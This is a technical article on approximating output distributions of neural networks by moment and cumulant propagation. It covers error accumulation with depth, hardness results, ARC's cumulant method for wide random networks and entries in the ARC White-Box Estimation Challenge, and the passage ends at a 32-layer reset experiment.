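The method comes from tracking things that nobody can observe directly, such as the intentions of drivers on a freeway. A computer stores a probability distribution over the possible situations. At each time step, it updates the distribution to account for the cars' movement, then corrects it using the latest sensor readings. The exact distribution soon becomes too large to store, because variables that start out independent quickly become dependent. With 50 yes-or-no variables, the computer would need a probability for each of about 10¹⁵ combinations. Boyen and Koller therefore carry out one step exactly, replace the result with the closest distribution that treats certain groups of variables as independent of one another, and start the next step from there.

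Thomas Minka's 2001 doctoral thesis applies the same cycle to Bayesian inference, where each step processes one data point instead of one moment in time. In a neural network, each step is a layer, and the simple family is usually the Gaussians.

### One neuron in numbers

The weights cause no error, because a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. The approximation is needed at the ReLU. If a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its output z has

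$$\mathbb E[z] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \mathbb E[z^2] = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of its area to the left of that point. Both formulas are exact. The variance of z is the second formula minus the square of the first.

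If μ = 1 and σ = 2, then Φ(0.5) is 0.691 and φ(0.5) is 0.352, so the output has a mean of 1.396 and a standard deviation of 1.488. The true output is exactly zero 31% of the time and is never negative. The Gaussian that replaces it has the same mean and standard deviation, but it is negative 17% of the time.

The replacement causes no error in the mean until the next ReLU. Suppose the next layer passes z through a second ReLU. Since z is never negative, the true mean stays at 1.396. But the formula, applied to the replacement Gaussian, gives 1.535, which is 10% too high, because the Gaussian includes negative values that z never takes and the ReLU sets them to zero. A third ReLU raises the estimate to 1.605 and a fourth to 1.647, so the error grows to 15% and then 18%. Each new error is smaller than the last, but they all have the same sign, so they add up.

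This chain is a hard case because each neuron has only one input. In a wide network, each neuron sums many activations, and such sums tend to be close to Gaussian even when the activations aren't. Wright, Nakahira and Moura cite this as a loose justification for the Gaussian assumption in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*.

### How neurons vary together

Frey and Hinton (1999), and later Gast and Roth, tracked only the mean and variance of each neuron, which amounts to treating the neurons in a layer as independent. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. Suppose that 100 neurons all copy the same input, which has a standard deviation of 1, and the output is their average. The output equals the input, so its standard deviation is also 1, but treating the copies as independent gives 0.1. Ignoring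 the dependence between neurons makes the standard deviation too small here, although it makes interval bounds too wide.

Avoiding this error requires the covariance of every pair of neurons. Wright and colleagues derive it as an infinite series, which can be written in terms of the covariance c of the two neurons' inputs:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)= c\,m_i'\,m_j' + \frac{c^2}{2}\,m_i''\,m_j'' + \frac{c^3}{6}\,m_i'''\,m_j''' + \dots$$

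Here $m_i$ is the mean output of neuron i, and each prime marks one derivative with respect to the mean of that neuron's input. For ReLU, the first term is the covariance of the inputs multiplied by both neurons' probabilities of being switched on. In practice, a program has to stop after a few terms. For two neurons with mean-zero inputs and a correlation of 0.5, one term gives 86% of the true covariance and two terms give 99.7%. If the inputs are identical, the figures are 73% and 97%.

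Kuang and Lin replaced the series with exact formulas for ReLU, for the smoother GELU function common in language models, and for three other activation functions. They also cover residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input. Handling these connections requires the covariance between the two, which for ReLU is the covariance of the inputs multiplied by Φ(μ/σ). In tests on Bayesian networks, whose weights are themselves uncertain, the exact formulas were about ten times as accurate as the series, measured by relative entropy. Those networks had a single hidden layer, so the tests don't show how the advantage changes with depth.

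Tracking every covariance takes about n³ operations per layer, roughly as many as running n inputs at n² each. On a network with five hidden layers of 400 neurons, Kuang and Lin's method took 88 milliseconds, while 65,536 sampled inputs took 1.79 seconds. At that rate, about 3,200 samples would have taken as long as the formulas. Neither set of formulas covers softmax inside a network, and attention depends on it, so exact covariance propagation doesn't yet extend to a whole transformer.

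### How noise erases old errors

Boyen and Koller measure error by relative entropy: the average, over the true distribution p, of ln(p/q), where q is the approximation. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Their theorem depends on how strongly each step scrambles the state. Take two possible current states and compare the probabilities they give to each possible next state. The mixing rate γ is the smallest overlap between any two such sets of probabilities:

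$$\gamma = \min_{i,j}\sum_k \min\big(Q(k\mid i),\,Q(k\mid j)\big),$$

where Q(k | i) is the probability of moving from state i to state k.

For example, suppose a switch flips with probability 0.1 at each step. If it is on now, it will next be on with probability 0.9 and off with probability 0.1. If it is off now, these probabilities are reversed. The two distributions overlap by 0.1 on each of the two states, so γ is 0.2.

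The theorem says that one step multiplies the relative entropy between the true and approximate distributions by at most 1 − γ. The proof splits each step into two parts. With probability γ, the next state comes from a distribution that is the same under both descriptions, so their disagreement is lost. Only in the remaining cases does the old disagreement persist. Sensor readings don't increase the relative entropy either, on average. If each replacement adds at most ε, the expected total is therefore at most

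$$\varepsilon\,\big(1+(1-\gamma)+(1-\gamma)^2+\dots\big)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

This is the same series as for a gain below 1. For the switch, the limit is 5ε, however many steps it runs.

Boyen and Koller tested the method on a model of freeway traffic with ten state variables, split into two groups of five. Over 1,000 steps the relative entropy averaged 0.0007, peaked at 0.065 and showed no upward trend. On a model of a water purification plant it averaged 0.006 over 3,000 steps. The choice of replacement greatly affected the error. In a further comparison on the traffic model, the error averaged 0.0006 with the split into two groups of five and 0.13 with a split that ignored how the variables influence one another.

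The measured errors were far smaller than the theorem's bound. For the two groups of five, the calculated mixing rate was 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the theorem only limits the total error to 25 million times the error of one step. The guarantee is weak partly because mixing rates fall quickly as a system grows. For 100 independent switches that each flip with probability 0.1, the whole system's mixing rate is at most about 10⁻²⁰, since two opposite settings of all the switches almost never lead to the same next setting. Boyen and Koller recover the single switch's rate of 0.2 by requiring the approximation to treat the switches as independent, even if they aren't independent in the true distribution. When the parts of a system influence one another, the guaranteed rate falls exponentially with the number of other parts that each one influences.

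### A layer without noise

A trained network normally computes the same output every time it receives the same input. Two inputs that lead to different outputs therefore have no overlap, so γ is 0 and the limit ε/γ is infinite. The theorem then guarantees only that a layer does not increase the relative entropy.

Something similar holds for total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Every event after a layer corresponds to an event before it. For example, the output of a ReLU is below 3 exactly when its input is below 3. Any difference in probability after the layer therefore already existed before it, so the layer can't increase the distance. Total variation also obeys the triangle inequality, which relative entropy does not: the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the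 distance from B to C. Hence, after L layers,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{true},\text{approximate}) \le t_1+t_2+\dots+t_L,$$

where $t_l$ is the distance between what layer l really produces from its Gaussian input and the Gaussian that replaces it. This is the whole argument that errors at worst add, and it needs no assumptions about the weights.

But $t_l$ isn't small. In the worked example, the neuron's output is exactly zero with probability 0.31, but a Gaussian gives that event a probability of zero. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore at least 0.31, and after four such layers the sum exceeds 1, the maximum possible distance. In a whole layer of 256 neurons, if each is off 31% of the time, independently, then at least one is almost certainly zero, while under the Gaussian none of them ever is. The distance is then within about 10⁻⁴¹ of 1, so the bound is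 useless after a single layer.

Measuring the distance after the next weight matrix doesn't help, because a random square matrix is almost always invertible and an invertible map preserves total variation distance. Each neuron's new input may be very close to Gaussian on its own, but the argument depends on the joint distribution of all the inputs.

A small total variation distance wouldn't guarantee an accurate mean. Suppose the true output is always 0, while the approximation gives 0 with probability 0.999 and 1,000,000 with probability 0.001. The distance is 0.001, but the means differ by 1,000. If the output lies between 0 and B, the error in the mean is at most B times the distance, but ReLU activations have no upper limit.

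Total variation ignores scale, which explains both its appeal and this weakness. If a layer doubles every activation, the total variation between the true and approximate distributions stays the same, but the difference between their means doubles. The guarantee that total variation won't grow therefore doesn't rule out growing errors in the mean.

Kuang and Lin use a distance that does limit the error in the mean. It is the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of any function whose first four derivatives never exceed 1 in size. If $\Delta_k$ is this distance after layer k and $E_k$ is the new error, then

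$$\Delta_k \le C_k\,\Delta_{k-1}+E_k.$$

The constant $C_k$ reintroduces the layer's gain. Kuang and Lin bound $C_k$ by a polynomial in the sizes of the weights. For a layer that doubles its input, $C_k$ is 16, because doubling the input multiplies a fourth derivative by 2⁴. Twenty such layers multiply an error in the mean by about a million, while the bound allows a factor of about 10²⁴. The bound also excludes ReLU, because it applies only to smooth activation functions.

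It does show how accuracy depends on the spread of the inputs. At any fixed depth, once the standard deviation of the inputs is small enough, halving it cuts the guaranteed error of exact moment matching by a factor of about 16. For linearisation, which approximates the network using its derivative at the average input, the factor is generally only about 4.

Adding noise would in principle restore Boyen and Koller's guarantee that errors fade, but the guarantee may not be useful in a wide network. Kuang and Lin also consider neurons that randomly output +1 or −1, where an input x gives +1 with probability Φ(x). If one state gives every neuron an input of 1 and another gives every neuron an input of −1, the two output distributions of a single neuron overlap by 0.32. For a layer of 100 neurons, the overlap is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Depending on the weights, the guaranteed limit on the accumulated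 error could then be tens of trillions of times the error from one layer.

### Accuracy at five and twenty layers

Theory gives little guidance on how the error grows with depth, so the evidence comes from experiments. Kuang and Lin built 36 networks with three inputs and one output, half with 5 hidden layers of 400 neurons and half with 20 hidden layers of 100. They left 20 networks with random weights and trained the other 16 to fit ten random data points. For each network, they used Gaussian inputs with standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 10, and estimated the Gaussian that best described the output from large samples. They scored each method by the relative entropy between its answer and that Gaussian, so the score tests only the mean and variance.

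For the widest inputs, the median error of linearisation was 340 times that of exact moment matching. The unscented transform, which runs the network on a few carefully chosen inputs and takes a weighted average of the outputs, had an error 33 times as large in one version and 2,000 times as large in another. For the narrowest inputs, where linearisation should do best, moment matching was still more accurate in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite result.

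These are large gains over other approximations, but they don't show how the error grows with depth, because the medians combine the networks with 5 and 20 hidden layers. Separating them wouldn't isolate the effect of depth, since the deeper networks are also four times narrower. The closest test of depth is a separate experiment on one random network with 20 hidden layers and sine activations. As the input variance shrank, the error of moment matching fell with the square of the variance, as the theory predicts, while the error of linearisation fell only in proportion to it. So moment matching kept its advantage for low-variance inputs through 20 layers, at least in that network.

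Good results from networks trained with these formulas are weaker evidence, because training can compensate for a wrong formula. Kuang and Lin describe a toy example in which the formula gives a variance of 2a when the true variance is a². If the data have a variance of 8, training sets a to 4. The formula's variance then matches the data, although the network's true variance is 16.

Moment matching can also fail within two layers. In an example from Kuang and Lin, a hidden neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next neuron outputs α if that value is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The true output is always 0. But the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the hidden neuron has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is above 3 about 2.3% of the time. With α = 1,000, the method gives the output a mean of about 23 and a standard deviation of about 149. Both errors grow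 in proportion to α, without limit. The example depends on a single neuron with only two possible values, which is about as far from Gaussian as an activation can be, and on a threshold that the true value never reaches.

### Why an exact closure is out of reach

Tracking the true distribution would remove the error, but this is difficult because the distribution can have so many pieces. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) proves that if the input is a mixture of Gaussians, the output of a ReLU network is a mixture of truncated Gaussians, which are Gaussians with parts cut away. The network behaves differently for each pattern of on and off neurons, and one layer of 256 neurons with 256 inputs can have up to 2²⁵⁶ patterns.

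No clever shortcut is likely to avoid this for every network, because finding the exact average output is #P-hard. The proof turns a counting problem into a network. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* gives a small example, the formula "x₁ and x₂, or not x₃", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Three ReLU neurons are enough:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_3),\qquad \text{output}=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b).$$

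The value a is 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both true, b is 1 only if x₃ is false, and the output is 1 if either a or b is. Five of the eight possible inputs satisfy the formula, so the average output is 5/8, or 0.625. The same building blocks can express any logical formula. With d variables, the average output times 2ᵈ is the number of inputs that satisfy the formula, so computing the average exactly is at least as hard as counting those inputs.

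The result also holds for Gaussian inputs, with one extra layer. The function ReLU(Kx) − ReLU(Kx − 1) is 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is above 1/K, so it turns a standard Gaussian into a fair coin flip, except when x is between 0 and 1/K. With K = d × 2ᵈ, these exceptions change the average by less than half of 2⁻ᵈ, so multiplying the average by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number still gives the exact count.

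Feischl and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, use a related encoding to turn the question of whether a formula has a solution into a problem of integrating a network. Their results apply even to sparse networks with three hidden layers and bounded weights, so a network doesn't need to be very deep to be hard to integrate. *Fast quadrature of neural networks via #SAT* (2026) translates in the other direction, computing a ReLU network's average over a grid of inputs by counting the solutions of a single formula instead of evaluating the network at each grid point.

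This kind of hardness concerns exact answers. For the three-neuron network, treating the coin flips as Gaussians and applying the ReLU formulas gives 0.663 instead of 0.625. About 10,000 random inputs are enough to estimate the average output of any such network to within about 0.01, however many variables the formula has. But distinguishing a 100-variable formula with one solution from one with none requires an error below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The proof therefore rules out an efficient exact method for all networks, unless counting solutions turns out to be easy. It does not establish how fast the error of an approximate method grows with depth.

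## The case that width pays for depth: cumulant propagation

An approximate method can beat sampling at estimating the average output of typical networks, even though no efficient method is likely to give the exact average for every network. In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, published such a method for wide networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues proved that at any fixed depth, a version of it beats sampling once the network is wide enough. The advantage shrinks as depth increases, and they conjecture that the error depends on the depth-to-width ratio, L/n.

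### One network, many inputs

The method uses the weights of a particular ReLU network to estimate its average output over inputs whose entries are independent standard Gaussians. The weights are random draws with variance 2/n, which makes the network critical, meaning that its average gain per layer is about 1.

Most theory of wide networks addresses an easier problem, averaging the output over all possible weights for a fixed input. That average is zero, because each weight in the last layer is as likely to be negative as positive. A single network's average output over inputs generally isn't zero, and finding it requires the actual weights. Wu and colleagues average over networks only at the end, when they score their estimates.

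Sampling with N inputs gives a normalised squared error (squared error divided by the variance of the output) of 1/N at any depth. Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so reaching a normalised squared error of ε² at fixed depth takes time proportional to n²/ε².

### Cumulants and the linear step

Cumulant propagation can track higher-order cumulants as well as means and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three neurons is the average product of their deviations from their means:

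$$\kappa_{ijk} = \mathbb E\big[(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)(x_k-\mu_k)\big].$$

When i, j and k are the same neuron, the third-order cumulant measures how lopsided that neuron's distribution is. The fourth-order cumulant is the average product of four deviations, minus the value that a Gaussian with the same covariances would give. Higher orders follow the same pattern.

The user picks a maximum order K, and the algorithm tracks cumulants up to that order. It starts from the input distribution, whose covariance matrix is the identity and whose other cumulants are all zero. A weight matrix then transforms each cumulant exactly. For the third order, the rule is

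$$\kappa'_{ijk}=\sum_{a,b,c} W_{ia}\,W_{jb}\,W_{kc}\;\kappa_{abc}.$$

This step introduces no local error, but it requires a lot of computation. At width 1,024 there are about a billion third-order cumulants and a trillion fourth-order ones, counting repeats.

### The ReLU step

The approximation happens at the ReLU. For each neuron, the algorithm rewrites the ReLU as a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated when the input is a Gaussian with that neuron's mean and variance. Stopping the sum at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the lowest mean squared error.

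The coefficients are easy to compute. Let m be the neuron's mean output according to the Gaussian formula. The k-th coefficient is then the k-th derivative of m with respect to the mean of the input. With these coefficients, the mean output is

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = m + \frac{m'''}{6}\,\kappa_3 + \frac{m''''}{24}\,\kappa_4+\dots,$$

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the neuron's own third and fourth cumulants. The Gaussian formula is the first term, and the others correct it.

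For the pair of ReLUs in the previous section, the correction removes 44% of the error. The true mean after the second ReLU was 1.396, and the Gaussian formula gave 1.535. The input to the second ReLU has a third cumulant of 3.34, and m''' is −0.109, so the correction is −0.061 and the new estimate is 1.474. The κ₄ term changes the estimate by less than 0.001. In a wide network, the higher cumulants start out much smaller than in this one-input chain.

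Similar formulas give the covariances and higher cumulants of the outputs. Each is a sum of products of Hermite coefficients and input cumulants, and the algorithm keeps only the terms large enough to matter for the chosen K.

### Where width helps

Width determines which terms matter. In the first layer, the covariance of two different neurons is a sum of n products of weights, each about 2/n in size. Their signs are random, so the total is about √n × 2/n, or 2/√n. Each neuron has a variance of about 2, so the typical correlation is 1/√n, which is 1/16 at width 256.

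For ReLU neurons with mean-zero inputs, the second term of Wright and colleagues' covariance series is about ρ/π times the first, where ρ is the correlation. This ratio is 2% when ρ is 1/16, and it shrinks further as the network gets wider. The algorithm therefore keeps only the first term when K = 2. Wu and colleagues find that including the remaining terms, as Kuang and Lin's exact formulas do, would barely change the error in wide random networks.

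This shortcut fails for the variance of a single neuron. A neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, and when its mean input is zero, the first term alone captures only 73% of its output variance. Using the shortcut here would repeat that loss at every layer.

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by using power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of the activations, such as the joint cumulant of $x_i^2$ and $x_j$. They expand the square of ReLU directly instead of expanding ReLU and then combining the truncated series. At K = 2, this amounts to using the exact Gaussian formula for each variance and the one-term rule for each covariance. For odd K, they track one extra number that summarises the next order. Mean propagation (K = 1) therefore tracks each layer's average variance as well as its means.

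When the team removed these two adjustments, the squared error no longer fell as the network got wider, and the method could not compete with sampling.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

At fixed depth, the squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ. The basic algorithm takes time proportional to nᴷ⁺¹. For K ≥ 3, a factorised version reduces this to nᴷ by storing the largest set of cumulants as products of smaller tables. However, its running time grows quadratically with depth instead of linearly.

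From these running times, Wu and colleagues prove that the method reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. This makes it faster by a factor of n, or 1,024 at width 1,024, apart from constants that could be large. The theorem requires a target ε² no larger than about 1/n², because at looser targets sampling is too fast to beat by that margin. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The team expects to be able to extend the proof to ReLU, and in its experiments the error for ReLU networks also falls as 1/nᴷ at large widths.

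The theorem treats the number of layers as a constant, so it says nothing about how the error grows with depth. For that there is only a conjecture, based on a rough analysis of the error terms:

$$\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the output}}\;\le\; c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^{K}.$$

The constant $c_K$ depends only on K. If the conjecture holds with equality, doubling the depth quadruples the normalised error at K = 2, and doubling the width as well restores its original value.

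The same formulas suggest that a higher order can be a poor use of compute in a deep network. Going from K = 3 to K = 4 multiplies the compute needed for the factorised version by about n. The same increase in compute would cut sampling's squared error by a factor of n, but the fourth order cuts the error by a factor of only about n/L. Each further order therefore loses a factor of about L relative to sampling. The method can still beat sampling if the network is wide, because its initial advantage grows with n.

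### Two to twelve layers at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and up to 256 neurons per layer. They estimated the true averages from about 17 billion random inputs per network. At width 256, the factorised versions compared with sampling as follows:

- **Two hidden layers:** the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000.
- **Four hidden layers:** it beat sampling by a factor of around 10 to 100.
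- **Eight hidden layers:** it fell behind sampling once K reached 4.

Over this range, the normalised error grew roughly as Lᴷ at the larger depths, as the conjecture predicts. In narrow, deep networks, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse, even before counting the extra computation. Some results there had a normalised squared error above 10, which is worse than running the network on a single input.

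Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, doesn't account for the gains at small depths, since it improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results for GELU and tanh networks resembled those for ReLU. However, the comparison counts arithmetic operations, and the team's programs often took longer to run than sampling.

The method had a larger advantage on rare events. In networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the team replaced the last ReLU with a test for whether its input exceeded 3, so the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. With N samples, an event rarer than 1/N usually does not occur, and guessing zero does better than sampling. For about the same compute as 5,695 samples, the K = 3 method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than 1/5,695.

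### A contest at sixteen layers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and invited others to improve them. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, gives entrants the weights of random ReLU networks and limits them to a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Entrants can use any method, including sampling. They must estimate the average activation of every neuron, but only the last layer counts towards the main score.

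The first networks had 256 neurons per layer and 8 layers. AIcrowd raised the depth to 32 for Phase 1, where variations on sampling tended to do best. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the organisers then chose 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers for Phase 2 to make cumulant methods more competitive. The depth-to-width ratio fell from 1/8 to 1/64. The Phase 2 budget was 2⁴¹ operations, enough for about 65,000 runs of a network.

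The score is the raw squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a minimum multiplier of 0.1 in Phase 2. Lower scores are better. An entry that exceeds the budget on a network is scored as if it had predicted zero for every neuron.

Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The prize ranking depends on a private re-run of each team's chosen entry on new networks. The scores below come from the public leaderboard in September, before that re-run.

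*Everything we tried*, a post by the one-person team 504aldo, gives the most detailed account of an entry. The team was in tenth place on 10 September. Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code under the contestant's direction. ARC's own K = 3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so the team first had to make it more efficient.

| Method | Raw squared error | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
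| Covariance propagation (K = 2) | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4% | 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ |
| First K = 3 version | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 49.9% | 2.22 × 10⁻⁸ |
| With a simplified fourth order | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 49.2% | 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Final published version | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 25.3% | 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Contest leader, 10 September | 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ | 15.8% | 2.70 × 10⁻⁹ |

Adding the third order cut the raw error about 90-fold. Adding an approximate fourth order halved the remaining error with almost no extra compute, because a single number per layer, multiplied by the covariances, could approximate most of the fourth-order statistics. Most later improvements only reduced the compute.

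The contestant puts the score for plain sampling at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which makes the published method roughly 200 times better. That score is plausible, because the typical activation in the last layer has a mean square of 1 and, by the calculation below, a variance of about 0.07 across inputs, so using the whole budget on samples would leave a squared error of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Sampling would need about 3.3 million samples, or 50 times the budget, to match the published method's raw error.

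### Why early layers still matter at the end

The published method uses most of its compute to track departures from a Gaussian that earlier layers introduced. Each ReLU layer creates some new third-order cumulants, and every later weight matrix transforms them. 504aldo stores each layer's contribution separately, so by the end of a 16-layer network it holds up to 15 of them. The program could drop old contributions if they shrank in later layers.

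Older contributions don't fade fast enough to ignore. In one test, keeping only the four newest contributions raised the squared error to 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, almost 50 times that of the published version. In a later test, keeping the four or five newest raised the error by a factor of between 6 and 14. Leaving out even one contribution made the error about four times larger.

A second experiment shows that cumulants unused at one layer can affect the estimates at later layers. To estimate the output of the next ReLU layer, the algorithm uses only two parts of the third-order table: the cumulant of each neuron with itself, and the cumulants that involve one neuron twice and another once. The remaining entries describe sets of three different neurons. The next weight matrix mixes all the entries, so some of the three-neuron entries contribute to what a later ReLU uses. Discarding the three-neuron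 entries at every layer made the squared error 45 times larger.

504aldo used two measurements to fit a rule for how accurate the second of these parts must be. A relative error of η in that part raises the final squared error by about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ × η². An error of 2% adds about 8% to the published method's final squared error. Setting η to 1, which is like omitting the part, gives 4.2 × 10⁻⁶. This is close to the squared error of covariance propagation, 3.93 × 10⁻⁶, which ignores third-order cumulants. The rule was fitted to small errors, so this agreement may be partly luck.

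Contributions become concentrated in fewer directions as they pass through more layers. One layer after a contribution arises, the 128 strongest of 1,024 directions hold about 53% of its strength. After five layers, they hold at least 92%. 504aldo used this to store contributions more than four layers old in 384 shared directions, and those more than seven layers old in 224. This cut the compute by almost a quarter and raised the error by about 5%. Using 256 directions instead of 384 raised the error by 22%.

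The contest leaders apparently found a way to handle the old contributions with less compute. In September their entries used about as much compute as 504aldo's would have used without any old contributions, and their errors were slightly smaller. Almost all of the published method's remaining error comes from ignoring or simplifying the higher cumulants. Rounding contributes very little, since doubling the numerical precision changed the error by only 0.004%.

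### Testing the conjecture at K = 2

The two contest rounds can be used to test the conjecture on networks that differ in both width and depth. Going from 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers to 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers cuts L/n eightfold. If the conjectured bound describes the actual error, the normalised squared error of covariance propagation should fall by a factor of 8² = 64.

The raw errors fell by less. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports a squared error of 8.37 × 10⁻⁵ on 100 public networks of the first shape. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) gives a score 24.85% below the baseline on 100 public networks of the second shape, which implies a squared error of about 4.05 × 10⁻⁶ for covariance propagation. The first error is 20.7 times the second. The leaderboard used different networks. If the minimum multiplier of 0.1 applied in both rounds,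 its errors were about 6.62 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.93 × 10⁻⁶, a ratio of 16.8.

The raw errors need dividing by the output variance, which falls with depth because a deep random ReLU network gives increasingly similar outputs to different inputs. Let c be the cosine similarity between the activations for two unrelated inputs. In a very wide network, one layer changes it to

$$c_{\text{next}}=\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)}{\pi}.$$

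The similarity c rises from 0 to 0.318 after one layer, 0.494 after two, 0.929 after 16 and 0.975 after 32. Activations keep a mean square of 1, and different inputs share c of that, so the variance is 1 − c. It falls from 0.0705 after 16 layers to 0.0253 after 32, a factor of 2.79.

Dividing by these variances changes the raw ratios to 58 for the public networks and 47 for the leaderboard, both reasonably close to the predicted 64. If the error falls exactly as 1/n², the change in width accounts for a factor of 16, which leaves a factor of 2.9 to 3.6 for halving the depth, compared with the 4 that the conjecture predicts. The error would then grow with depth to a power of about 1.6 to 1.8 instead of 2. This slower growth is compatible with the conjecture, which is an upper bound with an unknown constant. Two shapes can't settle the exponents, and the gap between the two sets of networks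 shows how much the answer depends on the sample.

In absolute terms, the error of covariance propagation nearly levels off with depth. Under the same assumption about width, doubling the depth from 16 to 32 layers raised the raw squared error by only 5% to 29%. The normalised error grew about threefold, mainly because the output variance shrank.

One likely reason is that deep layers add little local error. After 16 layers, a neuron's mean input is typically about 3.6 times as large as its standard deviation, so most neurons are nearly always on or nearly always off. A ReLU whose input stays on one side of zero is linear there, so it adds no error.

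Sampling benefits even more, because there is less variation to average out. In the 1,024-by-16 networks, covariance propagation uses about as much compute as 1,540 samples, and its squared error is about 12 times smaller than that of sampling. In the 256-by-32 networks, the same calculation gives 384 samples and a squared error of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ for sampling, which is about the same as covariance propagation's error on the leaderboard and slightly lower than its error on the public networks.

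### When depth grows in proportion to width

At a fixed depth, making the network wider always helps cumulant propagation, but designers often make wider networks deeper too. If the ratio of depth to width, L/n, stays constant, so does the conjectured bound on the normalised error. The compute needed for cumulant propagation with K of 2 or more, however, grows faster than the compute for a single run of the network. Sampling still needs the same number of runs to reach that error, so it eventually takes less compute than cumulant propagation.

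It is still an open question whether another method that avoids sampling can match sampling as depth grows. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* lists networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width as an unsolved case, and explains that the present method relies on random weights. Wu and colleagues believe that a sample-free algorithm can have an error that doesn't increase with depth, but they haven't found one.

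Their optimism rests on a broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any computation with a random input, some method can use the computation's structure to estimate the average output at least as well as sampling does. In December 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported evidence against a stronger conjecture, that such a method can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the researchers verified in the proof checker Lean. It disproves a version of the stronger conjecture that counts how often a method looks up parts of the computation, and makes the general version very likely false.

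The counterexample is a deep stack of random maps, with as many layers as each map has states. It doesn't contradict the weaker principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only slight evidence against that principle. They also found methods that achieve the speedup for several other problems, including the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, even in the worst case. For random ReLU networks, the known advantage over sampling still depends on the network being wide enough for its depth.

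## The case that errors cancel: a 32-layer test

Phase 1 of the ARC contest, in the summer of 2026, used random ReLU networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each. Covariance propagation is inaccurate at that depth, and several entrants replaced parts of its running estimate with exact values to find out why. They found that its errors partly cancel, so correcting one kind of error can make the final estimate worse. The cancellation was too weak to make the method accurate, and variations on sampling won the round.

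The evidence comes from contest reports, several of them written with AI help. The most detailed is *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026). The entrant, James Henry, directed the research and reviewed the results, and Anthropic's Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text.

### One step and thirty-two

Henry first measured the local error. He gave a single covariance-propagation step the true means and covariances, which he estimated from at least 100 million inputs per network. At layer 32, the squared error of the resulting means was 1.16 × 10⁻⁶. When he ran all 32 steps in sequence, the final squared error was about 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, or 52 times as large, so nearly all of the final error is carried error.

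A factor of 52 is small for 32 layers. At gain 1, local errors of equal size would produce a squared total 1,024 times that of one layer if they all pointed the same way, and 32 times if they were independent. An average correlation of 2% between layers' errors would give 52, though this estimate is rough because local errors vary in size. Henry measured a local squared error of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ at layer 8 on a different set of networks. If most layers had local errors of that size, even independent errors would add up to more than the observed total.

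Part of the error does have a consistent direction. The entrant pscamillo found that covariance propagation overestimates the final activations by about 0.8%. *A technique census of Phase 1*, Henry's survey of the published methods, reports that multiplying every estimate by 0.992 cut the squared error to about a third. Another team later fitted almost the same constant, but nobody has derived it. The error was also upward in the earlier example of ReLUs in a row, where each Gaussian replacement raised the estimated mean.

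### Resetting one part to the truth

Henry then ran the chain again, replacing one part of the estimate with its true value at every layer.

| Part reset at every layer | Final squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Means | 1.64 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Variances only | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Full covariance | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Exact means removed 97% of the squared error. Exact covariances raised it by two thirds.

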